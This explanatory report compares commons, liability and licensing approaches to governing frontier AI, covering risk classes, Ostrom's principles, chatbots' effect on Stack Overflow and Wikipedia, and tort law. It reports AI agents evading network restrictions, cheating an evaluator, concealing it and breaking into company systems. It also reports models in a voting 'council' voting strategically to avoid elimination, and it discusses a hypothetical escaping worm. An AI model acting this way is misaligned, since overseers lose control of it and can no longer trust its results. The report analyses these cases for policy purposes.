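# Governing frontier AI: commons, corporate liability and state licensing compared

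## What is being governed, and the three models in outline

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules and institutions that governments, companies and others use to try to control the most capable AI models. The field is young. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, its maker OpenAI called for licences for powerful models, the European Union reworked its AI Act to cover them, and governments held a first summit on AI safety, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2026 the US federal government was opposing state laws on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois had passed such laws anyway.

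People who want these models governed disagree about how to do it. Some would have a community hold the models in common and set the rules for their use. Others would let companies build what they like but make them pay for the harm their models cause. A third group would require state permission to train or release such a model.

### Frontier models and the people who handle them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means a single model can write, program, analyse data and operate a computer. The standard is relative, so a model can leave the frontier without changing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it a moving benchmark.

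Legislators need a firmer definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can estimate that number before training starts. But the number is only a proxy for capability, and a training threshold misses the gains developers now also get by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The California legislature seems to have expected such problems, since the state's Department of Technology must reassess the definition every year from 2027.

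Few companies build frontier models. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also building them in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies covered by SB 53 at five to eight. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this is a reason to start with the frontier, since the state can keep track of a handful of firms without a huge increase in its capacity.

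Chip makers supply the specialised processors for a frontier model, and data-centre operators, sometimes the developer itself, run them. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides on its release. It gathers data, trains the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and then refines it by rewarding the outputs it wants. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

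The developer's own staff use the model before outsiders see it. The leading companies have models in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell, and outsiders know little about how the companies use them. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. The law separately requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

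A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the model on servers it controls and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and close accounts. Or it can publish the model's trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been published. After either kind of release, deployers build the model into products, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. The use of these products also affects people who did not choose to use them.

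Every proposal must specify which of these actors it binds. CSIS notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered computing providers and auditors.

### Three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

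Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using a model to help cause harm. Biological weapons are the standard example. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

In a malfunction, the harm comes from the system's own failure. Malfunctions range from a false medical answer to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement came into question between May and July, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and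 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations expert body, reports that no human directed the individual steps. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also led the February assessment, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. The location matters as much as the behaviour when choosing between forms of governance, because the harm reached another company from inside the developer's own training and testing, which a rule that applied only at release would not have covered.

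Systemic risks come from widespread use, with no single misuse or breakdown behind them. Take jobs. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment so far, though there were some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A junior writer who cannot find work has no obvious defendant to sue. (European law uses "systemic risk" differently, for the possibility of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model.)

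### Why a company may spend too little on safety

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who have no part in deciding on it. Factory smoke is a familiar example. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives an example in which the harm is a matter of chance. A sprinkler system costs a restaurant 2,000 dollars and cuts the long-run risk of a fire from 4 to 1 per cent. A fire would do 100,000 dollars of harm, so the sprinklers prevent 3,000 dollars of expected harm and the restaurant should have them. An owner who must pay for all the harm from any fire will install them. If the owner expects to pay for only half, the sprinklers save the owner 1,500 dollars, which is less than they cost, and a rational owner leaves them out.

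The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks frontier developers are in the position of that second owner. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that training and releasing these models creates risks, some of them catastrophic, that the developers do not bear. He also argues in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers and their customers get most of the benefit while third parties carry most of the risk. Competition makes this worse, since a company that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

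Nobody has measured how large the gap is. Developers already bear part of the harm, because people can sue them under existing law and they would lose customers after a public disaster. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without any legal duty to do so. The argument depends only on a company bearing much less than the whole harm. Bengio and colleagues think this is likely where harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and they describe the reach of existing liability law as unclear.

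### The three models by four questions

All three forms of governance try to bring outsiders' interests into decisions that a developer would otherwise make alone, but they do so through different people and at different times. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares five proposals on why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. It leaves out "when" because the proposals rarely discuss the order of their measures. This comparison needs to include timing because it is the clearest difference between a licence and a lawsuit.

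| | Commons | Corporate liability | State licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The community that holds the model, under rules its members can change | The company decides how careful to be; a court decides what it owes | A public authority |
| When does the rule apply? | Throughout, before and after harm | After harm, though the prospect of paying works earlier | Before harm |
| What triggers it? | A request for access, or a breach of the rules | A claim by someone who has suffered harm | A plan to train or release a model |
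| Who pays? | Members and funders pay for upkeep and monitoring | The company or its insurer pays the victim | The company pays to qualify; the victim's loss stays with the victim |

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Garrido-Merchán distinguishes a commons from the alternatives by who holds the right to decide. Owners set the rules in a firm, and statute sets them for a regulator. In a commons, most of the people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A model that anyone may download and use without conditions is open access rather than a commons, because it lacks the membership and rules that a commons requires.

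Liability and licensing share a purpose, but Shavell's restaurant example shows how they differ. An inspector checks for sprinklers whether or not there has been a fire. A court hears a negligence claim, which alleges a failure to take reasonable care, only after a fire has done harm. Under other kinds of liability, a company may owe damages no matter how careful it was. Licensing goes further than inspection by making the activity unlawful until the authority approves it. Most existing frontier AI law is much less restrictive and calls for developers to publish their safety plans.

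### One attack under each model

Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model over the internet. A moderately skilled intruder opens an account, presents requests as routine security testing, and gets the model to find a way into software that shipping firms use to track cargo. The intruder's attack shuts the software down and costs those firms 2 billion dollars, though none of them is a customer of the developer.

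Before the attack, a licensing authority would have examined the model's hacking abilities and could have refused release, or allowed it on condition that only vetted security firms use the strongest functions. Whether that would have stopped this intruder depends on the tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in the world. In a commons, the members themselves would have decided who could use the model and for what.

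Under liability, a developer needs nobody's permission and decides for itself which precautions are worth their cost. Suppose better screening of accounts costs 30 million dollars and lowers the chance of such an attack from 3 to 1 per cent, reducing the expected damage by 40 million. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage will buy the screening. If it expects the courts to put half the loss on somebody else, the screening saves it only 20 million, so it will not buy it.

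During the attack, the licensing authority could suspend the developer's licence and order it to cut off access. Governments already have similar powers in other forms. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. A commons would rely on monitors who answer to its members and on sanctions that rise with the offence, from a warning to expulsion. Under liability, no official can step in, but the developer has a reason to close the account quickly because the damages it owes may grow by the hour. If the intruder were running a downloaded open-weight model on a private machine, closing the account would not stop the attack under any of the three approaches.

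Afterwards, the order of usefulness changes. Only liability is designed to compensate the shipping firms. The intruder has probably vanished or has no money, so the firms would sue the developer, and perhaps a deployer whose product the intruder used. They would have to show that the model made a difference, which means reconstructing what it did and for whom. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record of this as a precondition for any liability rule to work, because a harm must be traceable to an actor before that actor can be held liable for it. Even if the firms clearly win, they can recover only what the company's assets and insurance cover. The licensing authority could investigate, withdraw the licence and tighten the conditions for every other developer, but the licence itself doesn't compensate anyone. The members of a commons could expel whoever let the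 intruder in and rewrite the rules on access, but those rules wouldn't compensate the firms unless the members had set up a fund for outsiders.

SB 53, which belongs to none of the three columns, would add less than one might expect given the size of the loss. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which covers more than $1 billion in property damage. But the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that the intruder steered step by step would probably fall outside it, whether the loss was $2 billion or $10 billion.

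### Overlaps and other instruments

The three models can be combined, because a commons is a way of holding a resource, whereas liability and licensing constrain whoever holds it. A cooperative that ran a frontier model could need a licence like any company, and people harmed by the model could sue the cooperative. A licensed company can also remain liable for what its model does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gave the classic argument for using both constraints, which is that regulators know too little about the risk to set the right level of care, while the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when victims may not sue or the injurer may be unable to pay.

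Other instruments include taxes, subsidies, state ownership and private governing bodies. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider taxes that would correct harmful activity, spread its costs and gains more fairly, or fund regulators. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work, because the damage from releasing a model can't be roughly measured, unlike the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. He would subsidise safety research, which liability alone does little to encourage because rivals benefit from the research as much as the company that pays for it. He also notes that if a state took over the developers, private lawsuits and most ordinary regulation would become much less effective. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* allows for private governing bodies, which could, among other things, pass safety information between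 companies that might break antitrust law by exchanging it directly.

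## The case for governing AI as a commons

The modern debate about commons began with an argument that they fail. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing. Suppose ten herders use the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars but does 150 dollars of damage. The owner bears a tenth of the damage, 15 dollars, and comes out 85 dollars ahead, so every herder adds a cow. Together the ten cows do 1,500 dollars of damage. Each herder earns 100 dollars but loses 150, ending up 50 dollars worse off than if nobody had added a cow.

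Hardin saw few ways to protect a commons. A private owner could fence the pasture, or the state could keep it and ration entry by price, merit, lottery or queue. Nobody can fence the air or the sea, so for pollution he wanted laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. He was less hostile to shared rules than his title suggests, since the only coercion he recommended was the kind most of the people affected agree to.

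In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, a pasture with no rules on who may graze it or how much. The commons of premodern Europe always had such rules, according to Mazé's encyclopedia entry *Commons* (2024), and Hardin later changed his title to "The Tragedy of the Unmanaged Commons". Hess and Ostrom add in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007) that Hardin's herders barely talk to each other and think only of their immediate gain.

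Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), her Nobel lecture, that letting people talk in laboratory games reduced overuse of a shared resource and raised earnings, even though nothing bound them to what they said. In one series of games, eight players each decided how many tokens to put into a shared fund whose returns fell with overuse. They would have earned most by putting in 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. Outside the laboratory, Ostrom's colleague Edella Schlager compared 44 groups of inshore fishers. Thirty-three had informal rules on who could fish where, and 11 had no organisation.

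Ostrom first looked for particular rules that made commons last, but found none that worked everywhere. She instead identified eight broader regularities, or design principles, that long-lived systems tended to share and failed ones lacked. Garrido-Merchán restates them for AI, and *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance* (Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) restates them for shared data. The last column of the table below draws on both.

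| Principle | In a shared fishery | In an AI commons |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows which waters and which boats belong | Members know what they share (a dataset, a model, time on a computer) and who the members are |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Catch limits suit the fish, and those who take more do more of the upkeep | Those who use the resource contribute data, money or labour in proportion |
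| Collective choice | Fishers can change the rules | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them |
| Monitoring | Fishers, or inspectors who answer to them, check the catch | Members can audit where data came from, how the model behaves and how much computing it uses |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning comes before a fine, and a fine before exclusion | Penalties depend on intent and harm, from a warning to the loss of access |
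| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting on the quay | A quick internal forum, with agreement on which disputes go to court |
| A recognised right to organise | The government respects the fishers' own rules | The law recognises the trust, cooperative or licence through which members govern |
| Nested layers | Village groups belong to a regional body | Small commons keep their own rules and join larger ones for shared needs |

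Michael Cox and two colleagues reviewed over 100 studies of Ostrom's design principles in 2009, and two thirds of the studies confirmed that robust systems had most of the principles and failed systems did not. This is good evidence for the theory as applied to fisheries and irrigation, but Hess and Ostrom describe the principles as findings about small, homogeneous systems and leave open whether they apply to anything as large as the world's shared knowledge.

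### Which parts of AI resemble a pasture

Economists sort goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry, which Ostrom calls subtractability) and by how hard it is to keep people out (excludability). Ostrom's lecture sets out the four combinations in a table. Garrido-Merchán divides AI into data, computing power, models, evaluation knowledge and energy, and each has a place in Ostrom's table.

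| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resources, such as fisheries. In AI: rivers and aquifers that cool data centres; the volunteer time behind public websites | Public goods, such as weather forecasts. In AI: text on the open web; released weights; published tests and evaluation methods |
| Easy to keep people out | Private goods, such as food. In AI: computing power; metered electricity | Toll goods, such as theatres. In AI: closed weights; private datasets |

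Computing power is the easiest to classify. It is a private good, because a chip that is training one model can't train another, and its owner can refuse to share it. Energy is harder. A data centre buys electricity by the unit like any other customer, but it may draw its cooling water from a river that farms and towns also use. Evaluation knowledge is a public good, but one careless developer can spoil a test for everyone by letting its questions leak into training data.

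Models are not common-pool resources, because copying released weights leaves no less for anyone else, and a developer can exclude people by keeping the weights on its own servers. The computing power used to run closed models does run short, but that is an argument for sharing chips rather than models.

Hess and Ostrom answered this kind of objection in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (2003). The article separates an idea from the artifact that expresses it, such as a book, and from the facility that stores it, such as a library. Nobody uses up an idea by thinking it, but a library decays unless someone maintains it. A shared dataset also needs people to host it, remove errors, record where each part came from and deal with legal challenges, and an hour spent on one of these jobs is not available for another.

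This argument works well for datasets and encyclopedias. It is weaker for weights, since almost every product needs some upkeep, including software that nobody calls a commons. Garrido-Merchán also argues that the governance of weights is subtractable, because a developer chooses whether to serve a model from its own computers or release the file. But that choice determines who can use the model without using anything up.

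In *Common governance of data* (2020), the economist Diane Coyle concludes that "commons" is a metaphor when applied to data, because many people can use data at once without depleting it. Pollock makes a similar objection in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*. Coyle still thinks Ostrom's principles are the right place to start. A record of one person's heartbeat means little until a doctor compares it with other people's, so private ownership of individual records doesn't account for the source of most of their value.

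Common ownership doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument. Hess and Ostrom stress that the type of good does not determine who should own it, and that governments, firms and communities have all managed common-pool resources both well and badly. They even call the modern corporation a common-property regime, because it lets many people hold shares in one thing. People who want to hold frontier models in common therefore have to explain who the owners should be, and why, on grounds other than overgrazing.

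### Three claims under one name

Calling AI a commons can mean that communities should own the models. This is a claim about power and fairness, and it doesn't depend on any resource running out.

It can also mean that AI companies are depleting the public knowledge they train their models on. Researchers have tested this claim by counting what people contribute to public websites.

Or it can mean that safety is a shared resource which competing companies overuse. Hardin's account of pollution fits this better than his pasture example does. In that account, a factory owner dumps waste because treating it costs more than the owner's share of the harm from dumping it. Similarly, a developer that cuts a month from its testing gets an extra month of sales, while the added risk falls on everybody. This is an externality, as in the restaurant example, but here some of the risk falls on rival developers,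 who may all face a public backlash after one company's disaster.

The pollution comparison is a reason for rules, but it doesn't settle who should own the models. Hardin's own remedy was law or taxation. Ostrom's work suggests that developers might also restrain each other, and there are few enough of them to try. But the fishers she studied had a strong reason to keep their agreements, because they would run out of fish themselves if they didn't. Frontier developers could reach an agreement that suits all of them and still leaves most of the risk with other people.

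### Chatbots and the public knowledge they learned from

Huang and Siddarth, in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, describe how much developers owe to material that other people made and shared. Models learn from Wikipedia, books and billions of comments on the discussion site Reddit. OpenAI even used Reddit users' votes to choose which web pages went into the training data for its early GPT models. Huang and Siddarth worry that people will ask a model instead of visiting the sites it learned from, and so will stop contributing to them. They also worry that easily produced machine-written text of uncertain quality will fill the web and end up in the next round of training data.

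The first of these fears differs from overgrazing because a program that collects web pages doesn't use them up. The risk is that fewer people will write new ones.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, is a good place to test whether chatbots reduce contributions to a commons, because a chatbot can do much of the same job. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared weekly posts there with posts on four sites for which ChatGPT was a weaker substitute: Stack Overflow's Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts and two mathematics forums. Posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6 per cent relative to those sites after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The comparison rules out anything that affected all five sites equally, such as a general loss of interest in forums, as the cause. If ChatGPT also drew some people away from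 the other four, the true effect was larger.

Simpler counts show larger drops. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 543,533 answers in the period before ChatGPT's release and 425,391 in the period after, a drop of 22 per cent. Without a comparison group, though, it is unclear how much of that drop would have happened anyway. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites an estimated drop of 25 per cent within six months, with the largest drops in posts about the most widely used languages.

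A newer study, *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), examines which kinds of questions have disappeared. It covers over two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and uses an AI system to grade the difficulty of a random sample of 54,600. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7 per cent three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15 per cent to 53.8 per cent. The decline in easy questions was concentrated in subjects on which the site already held a lot of material, where a model trained on that material should do best. To check whether the mix of subjects was already changing, Han and colleagues repeated that part of the analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift.

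These figures are shares, so they don't show that people now ask more advanced questions. If a site went from 100 questions a week to 20, the number of advanced questions would fall from 15 to about 11 even though their share rose to 53.8 per cent.

How much the public has lost is unclear. When a beginner asks a chatbot how to end a loop, the public loses very little, because a forum answered the same question years ago. The loss is more serious when a new programming tool appears and its first users get all their answers in private, because nobody else can learn from them. Han and colleagues' data are mildly reassuring on this point, because questions about OpenAI's programming interface, a subject with little earlier material, rose from 0.008 to 0.150 per cent of the total.

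The results for Wikipedia are less clear. Google introduced AI summaries of search results at different times in different places, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used this to compare search visits to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German or French. The English versions lost a substantial share of their search traffic relative to the others. Fewer readers does not necessarily mean fewer contributions, but a site that loses visitors may later find it harder to recruit editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) reviews several studies of page views and treats the direct effect of language models as uncertain.

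*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) estimates human and AI contributions separately by fitting a mathematical model to Wikipedia's growth in the 33 months before ChatGPT and the 33 months after. The coefficient for human contributions falls from 0.7 to 0.22, and the one for AI contributions rises to 0.96. But the data are monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views, so the split between people and machines is an inference from the model. The earlier period also began in March 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home, which may have made human editing look unusually productive.

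Wikipedia's communities have begun to write rules on when and how people may use AI, as *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) reports, and the Korean-language community has adopted a language-model tool of its own. The herders in Hardin's account had no way to make such rules. Other data holders have instead restricted access. According to Garrido-Merchán, the supply of good openly licensed data is shrinking as rights-holders limit its use for AI training. These limits may protect the rights-holders, but they also turn a public good into something that only companies able to pay for access can use.

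There is decent evidence that chatbots have reduced some public contributions, especially routine programming questions, but much weaker evidence of a general decline in shared knowledge. Since new contributions are in short supply, the obvious remedy is to support the people and sites that make them. Huang and Siddarth suggest requiring AI companies to give high-quality data back to the public and having a consortium fund independent monitoring and auditing. Governments could do both without changing who owns the models.

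### Unpaid contributors and concentrated power

One argument for common ownership is about payment. Huang and Siddarth argue that much of a model's value comes from the digital commons, while its developer may keep most of the profit. They ask whether developers owe something to the people who made the material in that commons, particularly when a model then competes with those people for work.

It is hard to say how much, if anything, developers owe contributors. Many contributors also use the models and gain from them, as Huang and Siddarth accept. Some chose to publish under licences that let anyone reuse their work. Individual payments might also be tiny. A billion dollars shared among 100 million contributors would give each of them 10 dollars. Collective payment looks more practical, and Huang and Siddarth suggest shared ownership for people or communities who supply data for fine-tuning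 a model. This is easier to arrange because the contributors are known and the contribution is recent.

The other argument is about power. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) object that a few profit-seeking corporations decide what AI systems do and that outsiders can't examine how those systems work. They borrow the phrase "means of prediction" for the data, computers and expertise behind AI, and compare control of these to control of factories in an earlier age. They propose open models, public funding, democratic decisions about use, and community ownership of the tools.

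Kostakis and Tympas illustrate the point with an experiment by the YouTuber PewDiePie, who set up a "council" of AI systems that voted on each other's answers. The systems were told that any member that kept failing to win votes would be eliminated. They began voting for each other strategically, even when this produced worse answers. PewDiePie noticed the problem and fixed it by switching to simpler models. Kostakis and Tympas say he could do this because he controlled the whole system, but a large developer also controls its whole system. The experiment instead supports giving access to people with no financial reason to hide a fault, and a government could require a company to provide that access without taking its model away.

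Kostakis and Tympas also acknowledge an awkward precedent. In the 1990s the free-software movement hoped that GNU/Linux, an operating system largely written by volunteers, would spread power more evenly. It became ubiquitous, but much of the benefit went to the largest technology companies. Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that sharing just one layer of AI achieves little. If a community holds a model's weights in common but rents all its chips from a big cloud company and knows nothing about the training data, most of the power stays with those who already had it.

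Hess and Ostrom's article gives a reason to doubt that state ownership of AI models would work better than a commons. Many developing countries nationalised forests and fisheries that local people had been managing under their own rules. Governments often lacked the money and staff to keep anyone out, so a governed commons became open access in practice, and state control usually worked worse than local control had. The parallel with AI is loose, since a government could guard a few data centres much more easily than a forest.

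### Institutions that already exist

Te Hiku Media is a non-profit Māori media organisation in Kaitaia, a remote town in New Zealand. As Kostakis and Tympas describe it, the organisation wanted an AI model to help revive te reo, the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of recordings from 2,500 people in ten days. It bought its own processors at half price, trained the model locally with open-source tools, and wrote a licence meant to stop anyone using the data against the community.

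Te Hiku does well on three of Ostrom's principles. It has clear boundaries, because the recordings form a defined collection from a defined community and the licence defines how others may use them. Its rules fit local conditions, since the people who gave their voices are the ones who stand to gain from the language's revival. It also has a recognised right to organise, as a legal non-profit with its own licence.

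Te Hiku partly meets the principles of collective choice and monitoring. Contributors consented to the use of their recordings, but that doesn't mean they can change the rules for that use. The organisation can see how people use its data and processors because it controls them, though Kostakis and Tympas mention no regular checks. Nor do they describe graduated sanctions, a forum for disputes or any larger body to which Te Hiku belongs. Te Hiku therefore meets three principles and partly meets two, and their account gives no evidence that it meets the other three. It may not need many of these formal arrangements while it remains small and its members trust it, but a commons that let thousands of strangers use a frontier model would need all of them.

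BLOOM, a large language model, is closer to a frontier developer's product. The BigScience workshop, a research collaboration, built it in the open and released it under an open licence. The collaboration relied on public bodies for access to the supercomputers it used to train the model, so its members could decide how to build BLOOM but could not decide by themselves to build a successor.

Public computing schemes try to fill that gap. The National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC in Europe pool publicly funded computing capacity and open it to a wide range of users. Garrido-Merchán classes such schemes as commons, rating them strong on monitoring and legal recognition but weak on collective choice. Researchers can apply for computing time but have little say in the rules for allocating it. Garrido-Merchán's own test is who holds the right to decide, and by that test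 the schemes look more like a public service than a commons.

### Paying for a shared frontier model

None of these institutions runs a frontier model, mainly because of the cost. A commons would need many contributors to fund development, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. For example, 100 universities might be able to build a shared model for $200 million that would be worth $3 million to each of them. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead. But if they plan to release the weights to everyone, a university that pays nothing still gets the full $3 million benefit. Enough universities may choose not to pay that the model never gets built.

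Hess and Ostrom point out that the same difficulty recurs at every stage, because making and enforcing rules benefits all members of a group, whether or not they helped. Real communities often deal with this by excluding people who don't contribute. The universities could do that by keeping the weights to themselves, but most advocates of open AI don't want access limited to members. Taxpayers could fund the model instead, but the government would then probably want a say in the rules.

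Volunteers are unlikely to fill the gap. Garrido-Merchán cites the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued that large groups can outperform firms at producing information when they can divide the work into small pieces and combine the pieces easily. Writing an encyclopedia or a collection of test questions meets those conditions, but training a frontier model does not, at least with current methods, because all the processors have to work closely together throughout.

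Kostakis and Tympas reply that a community doesn't need a giant model, because small specialised models can match larger ones. They attribute today's energy-intensive systems to a business strategy of doing everything for everyone. Te Hiku shows that a small model can match larger ones on a particular task. But this doesn't help much with governing the frontier, because a community that runs its own language model gains no control over what the largest companies build, and those companies' models pose the most serious risks.

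### Open models without shared control

Some companies release a model's weights and call the result open, which can sound like a commons. Critics call this "openwashing" when the company keeps the data, the computing power and the decisions to itself. Hess and Ostrom's article offers a way to check whether such a model is a commons by dividing ownership into five rights: to enter a resource, to take something from it, to manage it, to decide who else may use it, and to sell the previous two rights. In most systems that people call common property, members hold the first four.

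Releasing a model's weights spreads access widely but leaves the main decisions with the company. People who download the model can use it and modify their copy, within the terms of its licence. This gives them the first two rights and a private version of the third. They have no vote on what the developer trains next, what data it uses or whether it releases another model. They also can't exclude anyone, even a user they believe to be dangerous, because the file is already public.

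### How large a community can govern itself

Even a frontier commons with secure funding and real voting rights would have to decide who its members were. Under Ostrom's principles, a commons has clear boundaries, and most of the people affected by its rules have a say in them. In a fishing village, the members and the people affected are largely the same, but the decision to release a model that is good at hacking could affect anyone with a bank account or a hospital appointment. A small membership would be deciding on other people's safety, while one that included everyone affected would not resemble the groups Ostrom studied. Coyle makes a similar point about data: people in small groups could watch each other and apply social pressure, whereas a system covering millions depends on institutions that people trust.

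To govern at larger scales, Ostrom proposed nesting, or more broadly polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies share the work and each keeps some independence. Her evidence included a 1970s study, with colleagues, of policing in 80 American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge many small departments into a few big ones. The study found that departments rarely duplicated each other's services, and that areas with many departments providing direct services such as patrols were more efficient. Services such as crime laboratories worked better with few providers.

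AI governance might divide along similar lines. Local or professional groups could hold their own data and set terms for its use, while a larger body ran the shared computers and tested the models. Nesting works less well for the decision to release a frontier model's weights, because the most permissive group could make that decision for everyone. It also does little for outsiders such as the shipping firms in the earlier example, which would have no vote at any level.

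## The case for holding AI companies liable

The shipping firms in the earlier example would have no vote in a commons, but they could sue. Tort law lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two have never dealt with each other. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that American tort law already covers frontier developers. They see tort law as a support for regulation and would choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil would put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps.

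### What a claimant has to prove

Most tort claims allege negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. Everyone owes a duty to the people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably endanger, so the dispute is usually about the breach. In the shipping example, better screening of accounts would have cost less than the damage it was expected to prevent, so a developer that skipped it failed to take reasonable care. Courts rarely have such exact figures, so they ask whether the company broke a safety law or ignored practices common in its industry, and treat either as strong evidence of negligence.

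To prove causation, the shipping firms must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. They cannot show this if the intruder would have got the same help from a rival's model. The link between breach and harm must also be close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible, which usually depends on whether harm of that kind was foreseeable. The firms may also have trouble recovering their losses, because much of the 2 billion dollars could be lost business, and negligence law protects income much less fully than bodies and property.

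To win a product liability claim against a producer, the claimant must show that the item was a product, that it was defective when it left the producer, and that the defect caused the harm. A producer is liable for a manufacturing defect, such as one badly made brake in a thousand, however careful it was. But every copy of a model is the same, so a claim against a developer will normally be about the design or a missing warning. The policy analyst Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that the American Law Institute's influential 1998 guidance has judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test close to negligence. Under that approach, the claimant normally has to describe a safer design that the producer could reasonably have used.

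Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers activities such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Even a careful defendant is liable if the claimant shows that the activity qualifies and that its danger caused the harm. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts rarely recognise new activities as abnormally dangerous, and they typically refuse to apply this rule to a manufacturer once it has sold the dangerous object.

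### An escape, a misbehaving agent and a criminal user

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe three hypothetical cases. In "careless development", researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment through a flaw and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners have a good negligence claim, because the company knew it was handling something dangerous and contained it badly. They also have the best argument for strict liability, because the company kept possession of the model. Product liability fits poorly, because the company had not sold or distributed anything.

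The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 resembles this case. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI says a research model it used only internally was mainly responsible. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), drafted for four non-profits suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover what its agents had done. If that is true, the delay is some evidence of carelessness. But the non-profits want a court order restraining the companies, so their suit won't decide what a developer owes the victim of an escape.

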